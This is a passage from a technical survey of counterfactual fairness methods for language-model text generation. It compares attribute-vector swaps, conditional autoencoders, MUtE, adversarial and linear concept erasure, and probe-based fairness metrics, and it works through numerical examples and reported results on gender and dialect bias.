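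One comparison used 40,000 artificial texts about a named person in some mood, where changing "Heidi" and "her" to "Hugh" and "him" gives a true counterfactual. A gender classifier gave the same answer for the swapped vector and the rewritten text in about 94% of cases. A mood classifier did so in 83% of cases when gender and mood were unrelated in its training data, and in 72% when women appeared in 80% of the joyful training texts and 20% of the others. The approximation was therefore worse for the biased classifier, which is the kind one would most want to test.

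Vector swaps were compared with human editing, using restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect of the meal. Changing the service from bad to good raised the predicted rating by an average of 1.36 stars with human editing and 2.02 stars with swapping. For food, the effects were 1.83 stars with human editing and 2.15 with swapping, but for noise, swapping understated the effect, giving 0.53 stars instead of 0.73. The swaps moved the rating in the right direction each time but did not always match the size of the change, which a fairness measurement also needs.

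The method also works on vectors for single words. After a gender swap, the nearest word to "bridesmaids" was "groomsmen" and the nearest to "chairwoman" was "chairman". But "dress" became "jersey", "maids" became "laborers" and "feminist" became "marxist", because a direction learned from gender labels also captures whatever tends to occur with gender in the data.

Swapped vectors can serve as extra training data. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, an occupation classifier was trained on the original biographies plus a swapped copy of each, which reduced the average change in its predictions under the swap from 0.088 to 0.003. This test used the same kind of swap as the training, so the result is weak evidence about other measures of bias. The gap between men and women in correct predictions fell only from 0.070 to 0.060, about as much as with linear erasure.

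### An autoencoder that takes the attribute as an input

Affine maps can only shift, stretch, rotate or reflect the activations. Simai and colleagues use neural networks instead, and their design more closely resembles COFFEE's pair of vectors. An encoder $e$ compresses an activation into a code of 512 numbers, $z = e(h)$, and a decoder $d$ rebuilds the activation from $z$ and the attribute $c$. The decoder has a learned vector of 64 numbers for each value of $c$. This vector acts as the attribute vector, and $z$ acts as the remainder. The language model stays frozen.

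The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|h_i - d(e(h_i), c_i)\right|^2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{HSIC}(z, c)$$

The reconstruction error makes $z$ retain the information the decoder needs. As in COFFEE, a separate attribute vector doesn't by itself keep gender out of the remainder, so the penalty is needed to remove it.

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures dependence by comparing pairs of examples. A function $k$, the kernel, scores how close two codes are, from 1 for identical codes down towards 0 for distant ones. With two groups, HSIC is proportional to

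$$\mathbb{E}[k(z_f, z_f')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z_m, z_m')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z_f, z_m)]$$

where $z_f$ and $z_f'$ are the codes of two random texts about women, and $z_m$ and $z_m'$ those of two random texts about men. With the Gaussian kernel that Simai and colleagues use, this is zero only if the codes of both groups have exactly the same distribution.

Suppose all women have the code 0, half of the men have −10, and the other half have 10. Both groups have mean 0, so matching the means would change nothing. The similarity is 1 between any two women, ½ on average between two men, and almost 0 between a woman and a man. The sum is about 1.5, so the penalty pushes the encoder to mix the groups.

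The encoder could lower the penalty just by shrinking all the codes towards zero. All similarities would then be close to 1, and the sum would be close to $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$ even though the codes still differed. Simai and colleagues prevent this by scaling each code to the same length before calculating the penalty. Unlike COFFEE's discriminator, the penalty needs no opposing network, and it doesn't reward codes that make a classifier confidently wrong.

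To swap the attribute, one encodes the activation $h$ and decodes it with the other value $c'$, which gives $d(e(h), c')$. Simai and colleagues prove that this is the exact counterfactual activation if reconstruction and independence are perfect and some further assumptions hold. In practice, training achieves neither perfectly, so the measurements matter more than the proof.

Simai and colleagues first tested how well the code separates gender from occupation. On BERT's original vectors, probes predicted occupation with about 80% accuracy and gender with over 99%. On the codes, gender accuracy fell to about 56%, close to the 54% from always guessing "male", while occupation accuracy was still about 74%. At a similar level of gender accuracy, Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear erasure method, kept occupation accuracy at only about 56%, or 61% when its training also used the occupation labels,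 which the autoencoder's training did not use.

The advantage also appeared with three other language models. On DeepSeek's vectors, for example, the autoencoder kept about 76% occupation accuracy at 57% gender accuracy, compared with 50–70% for Obliviator. The results for each method come from the best of five training runs, so a typical run might do somewhat worse.

Simai and colleagues ran a statistical test on tweets, using dialect as a stand-in for race, and found that some dependence between code and dialect remains. They tested 20 separate samples from each of two sets of tweets. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never detected a link. With 5,000, it detected one in 13 samples from one set and 10 from the other.

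The swap also worked well by most measures. With BERT, a frozen gender classifier assigned 99.9% of the swapped vectors to the new gender, and a frozen occupation classifier still reached 78.2% accuracy. But mean matching did just as well on both, and its fairness gap was only slightly larger (0.109 against 0.105). These measurements alone give little reason to train an autoencoder.

### Swapping the attribute while the model writes

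The difference is clearer with Llama 2 7B. Simai and colleagues added a short cue to the end of each biography to make the model continue it. They changed the activation just before the output head, the layer that turns the last activation into next-word probabilities. They trained the autoencoder on 50,000 such activations. In a first test, they swapped the gender once and looked only at the next-word probabilities.

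After the autoencoder's swap, the model ranked words of the new gender above words of the old one in 99.2% of cases, compared with 81.4% for mean matching, 90.2% for MiMiC and 92.6% for activation addition, another steering-vector method. New probes could recover the original gender from the autoencoder's output with 63.3% accuracy, down from 78.1% for the untouched activations. The other methods made it easier to recover, raising accuracy to 89–99%. Perhaps the shift itself helps reveal a person's gender, because its direction depends on that gender.

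However, the autoencoder's swap reduced accuracy in predicting the person's occupation from 56.2% to 49.5%, while the other methods lost at most two points.

The damage grows as the model writes more text. The autoencoder never rebuilds an activation perfectly, and the model chooses each word based on the words before it, so small errors build up. Simai and colleagues saw the worst case in a separate toxicity experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, where replacing every activation with its swapped version raised perplexity from 3.44 to 2,807. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, and lower values usually mean more fluent text. Encoding and decoding the activations without changing the attribute did similar damage, so the damage came from the reconstruction rather than the swap.

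Their correction keeps the original activation and adds only the difference that the attribute makes:

$$h' = h + \beta\left[d(e(h), c') - d(e(h), c)\right]$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose again that an activation is the single number 3 and that its correct counterfactual is 1. The decoder rebuilds the original as 2.6 and gives 0.7 for the other gender. A plain swap returns 0.7. With $\beta = 1$, the correction returns $3 + (0.7 - 2.6) = 1.1$. Both decoded values are too low, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the error. If the reconstruction were perfect, the two methods would give the same result.

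Simai and colleagues then let Llama 2 continue the biographies for 40 tokens (words or parts of words), with these results:

| Method | Perplexity | Occupation accuracy | Words marking the old gender | Words marking the new gender | Prefers new gender at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 2.28 | 56.2% | 13 | 27 | – |
| Plain swap | 8.97 | 49.5% | 0 | 8 | 99.2% |
| Corrected, $\beta = 1$ | 2.46 | 56.1% | 0 | 39 | 89.5% |
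| Corrected, $\beta = 1.5$ | 2.65 | 56.0% | 0 | 51 | 94.8% |
| Activation addition | 2.36 | 56.2% | 3 | 32 | 92.6% |
| MiMiC | 3.53 | 54.4% | 0 | 109 | 90.2% |

The correction fixes the fluency problem but loses much of the autoencoder's lead. Activation addition is much simpler and comes close on every measure, although it left three words of the old gender in the text. MiMiC produced 109 gendered words, compared with the unmodified model's 40. The extra words could distort a comparison of the two versions, because a realistic text about a man doesn't repeatedly mention his gender.

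The correction also weakens the separation. With $\beta = 1$, one can rearrange the formula as

$$h' = d(e(h), c') + \left[h - d(e(h), c)\right]$$

The bracketed term contains everything the autoencoder failed to reproduce. The penalty keeps gender out of $z$ but not out of the bracketed term, which can carry traces of the original gender into the swapped activation. The 63.3% recovery rate applies to the plain swap and may not hold for the corrected one.

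Another limitation is that Simai and colleagues changed only the final activations. They did this because later layers partly undo an earlier change by drawing on the unchanged activations of other words. But by the final layer, the model has already done most of the computation that determines its next word. A swap there can easily turn "she" into "he", but it may miss a bias that arises earlier, such as a tendency to give women less detail. The Llama experiment didn't test for this, because it measured only gendered word counts and fluency, with no quality measure Q to compare between the two versions.

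### One erased representation for a text and its counterfactual

An autoencoder loses information because it compresses. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, avoids this by using invertible functions. Each group $i$ has its own function $f_i$, which maps the group's activations onto a distribution that all groups share. The result, $f_i(h)$, is the erased representation. Since every group ends up with the same distribution, it no longer reveals the group. To get the counterfactual in group $j$, one runs that group's function backwards:

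$$h' = f_j^{-1}(f_i(h))$$

A text and its counterfactual therefore have the same erased representation. In the one-dimensional example, the functions could be $f_s(h) = h - 2$ and $f_t(h) = (h + 1)/2$, which give both groups mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Applying $f_s$ to the value 3 gives the erased representation 1, and applying the inverse of $f_t$ to that gives $2 \times 1 - 1 = 1$, the same answer as MiMiC.

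But this choice isn't unique. If the distributions are normal, $f_t(h) = -(h + 1)/2$ would also give the target group mean 0, standard deviation 1 and the right shape. The erased representation would be just as free of gender, but the counterfactual of 3 would now be −3. Perfect erasure therefore doesn't determine the counterfactual, and choosing one requires a further assumption. Saillenfest assumes that a change of group mostly shifts the activation along the line between the group means, as earlier research on language models suggests.

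The practical version builds the functions in many small steps, and each step does two things:

1. Rotate all activations in the same way, so that each coordinate becomes a new mixture of the old ones.
2. For each group and each coordinate, replace a value by its rank within the group, and convert the rank to the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution.

The first step already centres every group on zero, so the counterfactuals are mostly shifts. Later steps correct the remaining differences in shape. Saillenfest used 70 steps for the biographies and 150 for tweets. No gradient-based training is necessary, but a classifier has to predict the group of each new activation, and any activation it misclassifies goes through the wrong function.

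On BERT's vectors for the biographies, erasure with MUtE reduced the fairness gap from 0.164 to 0.091 and occupation accuracy from 80.0% to 70.2%. KRaM, an earlier nonlinear method, reduced the gap further, to 0.056, but accuracy fell to 51.2%. On tweets, the task was to predict sentiment, and the protected attribute was again race, inferred from dialect. MUtE left a larger gap than KRaM (0.094 against 0.084) and had lower accuracy (71.0% against 73.1%).

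Saillenfest also trained classifiers on 50,000 original activations and their 50,000 counterfactuals. On the tweets, this lowered the gap from 0.155 to 0.109. Counterfactuals from mean matching lowered it only to 0.154, and those from MiMiC's formula to 0.144. Accuracy hardly changed. On the biographies, MUtE and MiMiC reduced the gap by similar amounts, but accuracy was two to three points higher with MUtE.

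In the most direct test, Saillenfest swapped the gender in the vectors of 628 short biographies and used an existing model to turn these counterfactual vectors back into text. He then compared these texts with versions of the biographies in which simple rules had replaced the gendered words. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100, measures how many words and phrases two texts share.

| Source of the vector | Gendered words that match the new gender | BLEU |
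|---|---|---|
| Rewritten text | 98% | 78.7 |
| Mean matching | 46% | 61.0 |
| MiMiC's formula | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |
| Linear approximation of MUtE | 92% | 31.2 |

The simpler methods often changed only some of the gendered words. One of MiMiC's texts began "He received her BA". MUtE changed gender more reliably but also altered much else. The original version of that biography describes a man with a first degree from a college in Pennsylvania and a doctorate from the University of South Carolina. MUtE's version describes a woman whose college is in South Carolina and whose doctorate is from a university in Pennsylvania.

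Saillenfest argues that the simpler methods score well on overlap largely because they leave the text almost unchanged, but this doesn't justify MUtE's lower score. The rewritten texts differ from the originals only in gendered words, and the same reconstruction from their own vectors reaches a BLEU of 78.7, so most of MUtE's shortfall comes from the swap. If the two versions of a text differ in facts as well as gender, either could cause a difference in quality between them.

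The last row of the table comes from a linear function that Saillenfest fitted to MUtE's counterfactuals. It changed gender more reliably than MUtE did, with almost the same overlap. For this task, then, MUtE's advantage over the other linear methods must come from which activations it pairs with each other, not from its ability to transform them nonlinearly.

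## How attribute information survives the separation

Swapping the attribute produces a correct counterfactual only if the rest of the representation contains no information about the attribute that the generator can use. In adversarial training, the usual sign of success is a discriminator that predicts the attribute no better than chance. This is weak evidence because the model has adjusted its vectors to defeat only that discriminator as it was during training. A second network of the same design, trained from scratch on the final vectors, may still be able to predict the attribute. Researchers use the term "leakage" for the information that such a probe can recover.

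### Probes that succeed where the discriminator failed

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether vectors of tweets leaked demographic information about the people who wrote them. They trained a network to turn each tweet into a vector and predict from it either the tweet's sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. At the same time, they trained a discriminator to predict the writer's race (using dialect as a proxy), gender or age group from the same vector. Each attribute had two groups of equal size, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

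The discriminators ended up with close to 50% accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a probe with the same architecture on the same tweets.

| Task | Attribute | Probe accuracy without a discriminator | Probe accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
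| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some information, but for gender it lowered the probe's accuracy by only 1.6 of the 10.1 points above chance. The test also made adversarial training look more effective than it was, because the probe was trained on the same tweets as the network. With 166,000 new tweets, the probe for race in the sentiment task reached 59.7% instead of 56.0%.

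Elazar and Goldberg trained ten probes to see what was leaking, and selected the tweets for which at least nine probes correctly predicted the author's race. Examples include "Naw im cool" and "Going over Bae house", which contain words and constructions that hint at race, but not the most obvious ones. Tweets that the probes consistently classified correctly also tended to contain rarer words than tweets that split the probes evenly. These words may have appeared too rarely in training for it to remove what they reveal.

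Using five discriminators at once lowered the probe's accuracy in recovering race only slightly, from 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. Accuracy was higher when four fifths of the happy tweets came from one racial group and four fifths of the sad ones from the other. The probe then reached 60.6% after ordinary adversarial training, and 64% to 69% when the discriminator was larger. This imbalanced data is closer to a recommender's, where gender and taste are related.

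### A rewriter that works despite the leakage

Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, found a much wider gap between the discriminator's accuracy and the probe's. They studied an autoencoder that rewrites restaurant reviews with the opposite sentiment. Its latent state, the code for a review, should contain no information about sentiment. As they raised the discriminator's weight in the training objective from 0 to 10, its accuracy fell from 89.5% to 51.9%, but the accuracy of a new probe with the same architecture fell only from 93.8% to 85.2%. At a weight of 0.1, the discriminator's accuracy was 57.6% and the probe's was 94.5%, slightly higher than without adversarial training.

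Sentiment is easy to detect in a review, so we shouldn't expect this much leakage for gender. But the experiment also raised the question of whether the latent state needs to be free of the attribute at all.

Subramanian and colleagues replaced the discriminator with back-translation. The model rewrites a positive review as a negative one, then receives its own negative version with the label "positive" and learns to reproduce the original. Because the label contradicts the text, the decoder has to learn to follow the label and overwrite the old sentiment. A classifier found the intended sentiment in 87% of the model's rewritten reviews, and the rewrites had an average BLEU overlap of 54.5 with their originals. Adding a discriminator left the sentiment score almost unchanged, at 86%, but lowered the overlap to 45.5. Separation was therefore unnecessary for rewriting and even did some harm.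 The survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) describes later methods that also abandoned separation. Some of them edit an autoencoder's code repeatedly until a classifier assigns it the new style with high confidence.

This is only partly reassuring for attribute swaps. Back-translation trains the decoder on many cases where the label and the latent state disagree. In COFFEE's first stage, by contrast, a woman's remainder always comes with $r_{female}$, so the generator never learns which to follow when they conflict. Rewriting also only requires the new attribute to be recognisable, while a fairness test requires Q to change by the right amount. Overwriting also worked much less well for gender. A classifier recognised the intended gender in 59.1% of the rewritten reviews, compared with 50% for unchanged copies.

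### What linear guarantees cover

Some erasure methods avoid the contest with a discriminator and remove the attribute by linear algebra. The best known is Iterative Null-space Projection (INLP), from 2020:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors $h$, and call its weights $w$.
2. Remove the component of every vector that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{|w|^2}\, w$$

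3. Train a new linear classifier on the results, and repeat until none does better than chance.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from 2023, uses a formula to compute the projection in a single step. The result provably contains no linearly accessible information about the attribute.

INLP and LEACE don't protect against nonlinear probes. In the earlier example where all women had the code 0 and men had −10 or 10, the groups had the same mean, so both methods would leave the codes unchanged. But a probe that can square the code gets 0 for every woman and 100 for every man. A text generator is a deep nonlinear network and could do the same, so protecting its input against linear probes isn't enough.

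One could extend the vector with the squares of its entries, or with many other nonlinear features, and then apply linear erasure to the longer vector. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, object that this stops only probes that are linear in those features, so a probe that combines them nonlinearly may still recover the attribute.

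### What nonlinear removal costs

Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, tries to make the vectors fully independent of the attribute. Like the conditional autoencoder of Simai and colleagues, it uses HSIC to measure dependence. It works in rounds, and each round has two steps:

1. A small network transforms the vectors. Its training lowers their dependence on the attribute and keeps up their dependence on the original vectors. If labels for the main task are available, it also keeps up their dependence on those.
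2. From the network's output, the method computes new features that have zero covariance with the attribute and are as closely related as possible to the information worth keeping. These features are the input to the next round.

The rounds continue until probes predict the attribute little better than chance. Akbari and colleagues used ten probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines, an older kind of classifier) and reported the highest accuracy among them, because a single probe can miss information that remains. When the researchers replaced the rounds with one larger network, the neural probes fell to chance, but a support vector machine still reached about 80% accuracy. After they compressed the vectors to fewer dimensions, the neural probes did about as well as the support vector machine, which shows that the information had been there in a form that made the neural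 probes hard to train.

Simai and colleagues found a similar effect with toxicity in Qwen2.5-7B. Probes detected toxicity with 86.8% accuracy in the original activations and 71.3% after MiMiC shifted them. But MiMiC is an invertible formula, so it can't destroy information. When the researchers reversed the shift, new probes reached 84.9% accuracy.

On BERT's vectors for biographies and tweets, the best earlier erasure methods left probe accuracy 8–14 percentage points above chance, while Obliviator brought it down to about chance. Akbari and colleagues also tried to make a five-layer network memorise the attribute labels of its own training examples, which it could hardly do by the end of the erasure. This is stronger evidence of erasure than failure on new examples, though they acknowledge that it is not a theoretical guarantee.

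How much useful information is lost when an attribute is removed depends on how closely the two are related. Akbari and colleagues measured this on tweets, using vectors from DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emojis. They stopped the erasure at several levels of race leakage and recorded how well a classifier could still predict sentiment.

| Accuracy of probes for race | Sentiment accuracy, groups balanced | Sentiment accuracy, groups split 80/20 |
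|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 57.8% |

When the groups were balanced, removing most of the information about race lowered the sentiment classifier's accuracy by less than one point. When 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, it lowered accuracy by almost 15 points, to not far above guessing. The last traces of an attribute also take the longest to remove. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, Obliviator took 22 seconds to lower the accuracy of gender probes from 99% to 70%, and more than five minutes to lower it from 60% to chance.

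Part of this loss of accuracy comes from the model and the method. Akbari and colleagues lost less accuracy in predicting occupation when they used vectors from larger language models. They conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a fixed link in the world. The comparison of Obliviator with Simai and colleagues' autoencoder showed that the method also matters. But where gender and taste in films overlap, good recommendations may require some leakage.

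### What leakage does to a swap

Suppose that a group of men and a group of women have the same tastes and habits, so that any difference between their texts is due to gender. Let the number of features in a text be

$$Q = 5 + [r_a \text{ is } r_{male}] + [r_u \text{ reveals a man}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A man's text then has seven features and a woman's has five, so the real gap is 2. If one gives the woman $r_{male}$, her text has six features, because her remainder still marks her as a woman. The swap shows a gap of only 1.

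Training that closes the gap between the two versions of each person can now succeed by its own measure and still leave real unfairness:

| | Before training | Generator ignores $r_a$ | Generator relies on $r_u$ instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Man with $r_{female}$ | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Woman | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Woman with $r_{male}$ | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Gap shown by the swap | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Real gap | 2 | 1 | 2 |

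In the simplest outcome, the generator stops using the attribute vector, which leaves a real gap of 1. The last column shows a worse outcome, where the generator has learned to count the leaked information double. The swap then shows no gap, even though men's texts still have two more features than women's. This could happen if training also rewards the generator for reproducing the original reviews, because it can match the old averages without penalty by relying on the remainder.

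Real leakage is usually less complete. With two groups of equal size, a probe with accuracy $p$ predicts "man" more often for men than for women, by a difference of $2p - 1$. This difference is 0.12 for the 56.0% accuracy in Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment task and 0.26 for the 63.1% in their mentions task. If a generator detected gender in the remainder as accurately as the weaker of these probes, and added one feature whenever it detected a man, the hidden gap would be 0.12 features, compared with about half a feature for the untreated film generator. The generator might detect more than the probe does, in which case the gap would be larger.

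### Information that the generator doesn't use

Not every leak affects the output. Suppose one number in the remainder records gender perfectly, but the generator multiplies it by zero. A probe would then predict gender from the remainder with 100% accuracy, yet the leak would have no effect on Q, and the swap would give the right answer.

A generator can change the attribute its text expresses without removing the original from its internal state. Subramanian and colleagues' rewriter could change a review's sentiment although it was not trained to remove the old sentiment from its latent state. In Simai and colleagues' test of Llama 2, activation addition made the original gender easier to recover, yet the model usually preferred words of the new gender.

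A probe therefore can't show how much a leak matters. A more direct test is to change the leaked information, for example by shifting women's remainders by the difference between the groups' means, and then count the features again. If Q stays the same, the generator doesn't use that part of the leak.

### Probe accuracy as a measure of fairness

Cui, Wang and Ning (2026), in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, use probe results as their measure of counterfactual fairness. Their recommender is a small Llama model that picks a film or an insurance product from a list. Their definition resembles that of Kusner and colleagues, but they consider it infeasible to test every counterfactual prompt. Instead, they train a probe to predict the attribute from the vector by which the model represents the whole prompt, and calculate

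$$\Delta_{CL} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\mathrm{AUC}_i - 0.5\right|$$

for an attribute with $m$ groups. $\mathrm{AUC}_i$ is the probability that the probe gives a random member of group $i$ a higher score for belonging to it than a random person from outside. Guessing gives 0.5, so a $\Delta_{CL}$ of zero means that the probe has found nothing.

When the untreated model recommended films from a user's viewing history, $\Delta_{CL}$ for gender was 21.9 percentage points. Cui and colleagues' method reduced it to 0.9, but the model's first choice was then right only 39.7% of the time, down from 58.0%. A version that treated gender, age and occupation together reduced the average $\Delta_{CL}$ to 0.17 points, and its first choice was right 56.1% of the time. These experiments didn't change any user's gender or compare the resulting recommendations, although Cui and colleagues describe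 the results as near-ideal counterfactual fairness.

A perfect score against every possible probe would show that the vector is independent of gender. If the recommendation depends on nothing else about the user, men and women as groups then get the same distribution of recommendations, which is demographic parity. As in Silva's counterexample, counterfactual fairness doesn't follow. Suppose half of the men and half of the women like horror films, and the vector is a single number that is 1 for women who like horror and men who don't, and 0 for everyone else. It is 1 for half of each group, so no probe can predict gender from it. But changing a person's gender while keeping their taste the same flips the number, which can change the recommendation.

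Nor does the failure of one probe show that all others would fail. This is a particular concern here because of how the method works. Cui and colleagues add nonlinear features to the vector, apply INLP to the longer vector, and then keep only the block of the projection matrix that acts on the original coordinates. Such a block is generally not a projection. For instance, removing the direction $(1, 1)$ from a vector with two coordinates requires the matrix

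$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & -1/2 \\ -1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the first coordinate is the original one, the remaining block is the single number ½. Multiplying by it halves the coordinate, which removes no information. The full method may likewise shrink the attribute's directions without eliminating them, which could make them harder for a probe to find.

A probe of the remainder can't measure the fairness of a generator like COFFEE's, because the attribute vector is designed to carry gender. Even if the remainder contained no gender information, $r_{male}$ could still add two features to every man's text. A clean remainder would support the accuracy of the swap used to measure those two features.

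## When changing the attribute vector gives a valid counterfactual

Even if no probe can find gender in the remainder, the swap may be wrong, because it can match each man with the wrong woman even when the remainder is completely free of gender.

### Conditions for an exact swap

Simai and colleagues prove that their autoencoder's swap is exact under ideal conditions. They assume that an activation $h$ depends on only two things, the attribute $c$ and the person's remaining traits $u$, so that $h = f(u, c)$, and that different combinations always give different activations. The right counterfactual is then $f(u, c')$. The swap $d(e(h), c')$ returns exactly this if:

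- the decoder rebuilds every activation perfectly from its code and its true attribute
- the code is independent of the attribute
- the traits $u$ are independent of the attribute
- the distribution of $u$ is asymmetric, which means that one can't exchange traits with each other and leave every trait as common as before.

Perfect reconstruction means that people of the same sex with different traits never share a code. Since men's and women's codes have the same distribution, each code stands for one trait among men and one equally common trait among women. If no two traits are equally common, each code must stand for the same trait in both groups. The code then depends on $u$ alone, and the decoder returns the right counterfactual.

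The need for asymmetry is easiest to see when it fails. Suppose that half of all men and half of all women like comedy, and the rest like horror. An encoder could use these codes:

| Code | Among men | Among women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Likes comedy | Likes horror |
| 2 | Likes horror | Likes comedy |

The decoder also receives the person's sex, so it can rebuild every activation. Half of each sex has code 1, so the code carries no information about sex. But swapping the sex of a man who likes comedy produces a woman who likes horror.

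Now suppose that 70% of each sex likes comedy. With the same codes, 70% of men and only 30% of women would have code 1, and the independence penalty would be positive. If the two codes are far apart, the HSIC expression for two groups is about 0.32. With a 51/49 split it would be only 0.0008, so the penalty would do little to prevent the wrong pairing during training.

The asymmetry condition can't hold for traits that vary continuously, as many do. For example, if we rank people by how much they like comedy, then move everyone in the bottom half up by half the ranking and everyone in the top half down by the same amount, every level of enthusiasm is as common as before. Simai and colleagues state the theorem for discrete traits, so it gives no guarantee for real activations, which are continuous.

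The theorem also avoids the problem of Silva's unobservable $\rho$ only by assuming that the same traits $u$ determine a person's activation in both groups.

Perfect reconstruction is unrealistic, so Simai and colleagues add a result for imperfect autoencoders. If the average squared reconstruction error is at most $\varepsilon$, one can recover $u$ with an average squared error of at most $L^2 \varepsilon$, where $L$ limits how much a small change in the activation can change the inferred traits. This bound covers the information the autoencoder retains. It does not guarantee that the swap returns the right counterfactual, since even the wrong pairing above has no reconstruction error and loses no information.

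### When taste and gender are related

The condition that traits are independent of the attribute is also unrealistic for films. Suppose that 70% of men like horror and 70% of women like comedy. The penalty discourages a code that records taste, because taste reveals something about sex. Training instead favours a code that records whether a person shares the majority taste of their own sex. This code reveals nothing about sex, because 70% of each group shares the majority taste, and it allows perfect reconstruction when combined with the person's sex. Changing the sex attribute then turns a man who likes horror into a woman who likes comedy.

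Simai and colleagues used a simulation with known true counterfactuals to test how much such relations matter. Each artificial person had three normally distributed traits and belonged to one of four groups. The traits and group together determined a vector of 16 numbers. A setting $\alpha$ controlled how strongly the first trait was related to the group, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the trait determined the group completely). They trained a new autoencoder for each setting and measured the squared distance between the swapped vector and the true counterfactual.

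| $\alpha$ | Error after the swap | Error if one changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 1.530 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 1.533 |
| 0.75 | 0.118 | 1.537 |
| 1 | 0.206 | 1.544 |

The error grew about 19-fold but stayed far below the error from changing nothing. The swap worked well at $\alpha = 0$ even though normal distributions are symmetric, perhaps because a similar encoding for all groups is easier for a network to learn. The simulation made this particularly easy because three of the 16 numbers were the traits themselves, and it may be harder with real activations.

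A classifier assigned the swapped vectors to the intended group in 100% of cases at every setting, so it didn't register the growing error.

### One vector for a whole group

Because each group in COFFEE shares one attribute vector, the difference between $r_{male}$ and $r_{female}$ can only reflect what is typical of each group. Suppose women's reviews mention special effects once on average, men's mention them twice, and one woman mentions them three times. If the contributions of the attribute vector and the remainder add up, her remainder accounts for the two mentions above the average for women. With $r_{male}$, her count becomes $2 + 2 = 4$. But as a man she might still have mentioned special effects three times. The swap applies the average difference between the groups to her, and that difference may be only a stereotype in her case.

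A real generator can combine the vectors in more complicated ways, so $r_{male}$ may change a horror fan's text more than a comedy fan's. The generator still learns these patterns from other people with similar remainders, because the data contain no reviews that this woman wrote as a man.

If the gender vector also encodes stereotypes, swapping it gives the wrong answer about what a particular woman would have received had she been a man. The swap can still show how the generator uses gender, since the stereotypes are part of that use.

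### Direct, mediated and spurious effects

"Had she been a man" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify how much of her life changes with her gender. In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Plečko (2026) divides the difference in outcomes between two groups into three parts. The direct effect goes straight from the attribute to the outcome. The mediated (or indirect) effect passes through things the attribute influences, such as education. The spurious effect comes from background characteristics, such as age, that differ between the groups but aren't caused by the attribute.

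Let $A$ be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let $Q_{a, W_b}$ be the quality of the text a person would get if their gender were $a$ and their habits $W$ were those they would have had with gender $b$. The three parts are

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[Q_{1, W_0} - Q_{0, W_0} \mid A = 0]$$

$$\text{mediated} = \mathbb{E}[Q_{1, W_1} - Q_{1, W_0} \mid A = 0]$$

$$\text{spurious} = \mathbb{E}[Q_{1, W_1} \mid A = 1] - \mathbb{E}[Q_{1, W_1} \mid A = 0]$$

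They add up to the difference between the averages for men and women.

For example, let $W$ be the number of sentences in a user's typical review and $Z$ the user's age, and suppose that

$$Q = 4 + 0.1A + 0.3W + 0.01Z$$

Women write four sentences. Being a man adds one sentence, perhaps because of how boys grow up. The women on the site happen to be 30 years old on average and the men 40. Women's texts then mention 5.5 features on average and men's texts 6. The direct effect accounts for 0.1 of this 0.5 gap, the mediated effect for 0.3 and the spurious effect for 0.1.

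The result of a swap depends on what the remainder contains:

| Counterfactual for a woman | Parts included | Change in Q |
|---|---|---|
| Swap, and the remainder keeps her sentence count and age | Direct | 0.1 |
| Kusner and colleagues' three steps | Direct and mediated | 0.4 |
| Swap, and the remainder is independent of gender | All three | 0.5 |

If the remainder describes the woman as she is today, it keeps her short reviews fixed, so the swap misses how gender affected her earlier in life. Similarly, in the car insurance example, if the remainder contained the driver's preference for red cars, changing the driver's race would leave the price unchanged, and the unfair insurer would pass the test.

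A remainder independent of gender can record only how far the woman's sentence count and age are from the averages for women. The attribute vector has to supply those averages, so swapping it changes her age as well as her habits. With a perfect discriminator, the result would therefore go past the 0.4 that the original definition requires. Wang and colleagues trained the film generator without the discriminator's term, so its swap could correspond to either of these cases or to something in between.

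A language model can also misrepresent these pathways. Plečko used ten open models to generate stories about people whose race, sex and age came from US surveys. Another model extracted facts such as education, income and marijuana use from the stories. In the survey data, Black and Hispanic people were 3.8 percentage points less likely than White people to use marijuana every month, after accounting for sex, age, education and income. In stories by Google's Gemma 3 27B, they were 4.3 points more likely. Of all the pathways that disadvantage the protected group in reality, the models reversed 7–44% and exaggerated 15–44%, depending on the model. An attribute vector extracted from such a model could encode a group difference that doesn't exist in the population.

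### Rewriting a text as a causal counterfactual

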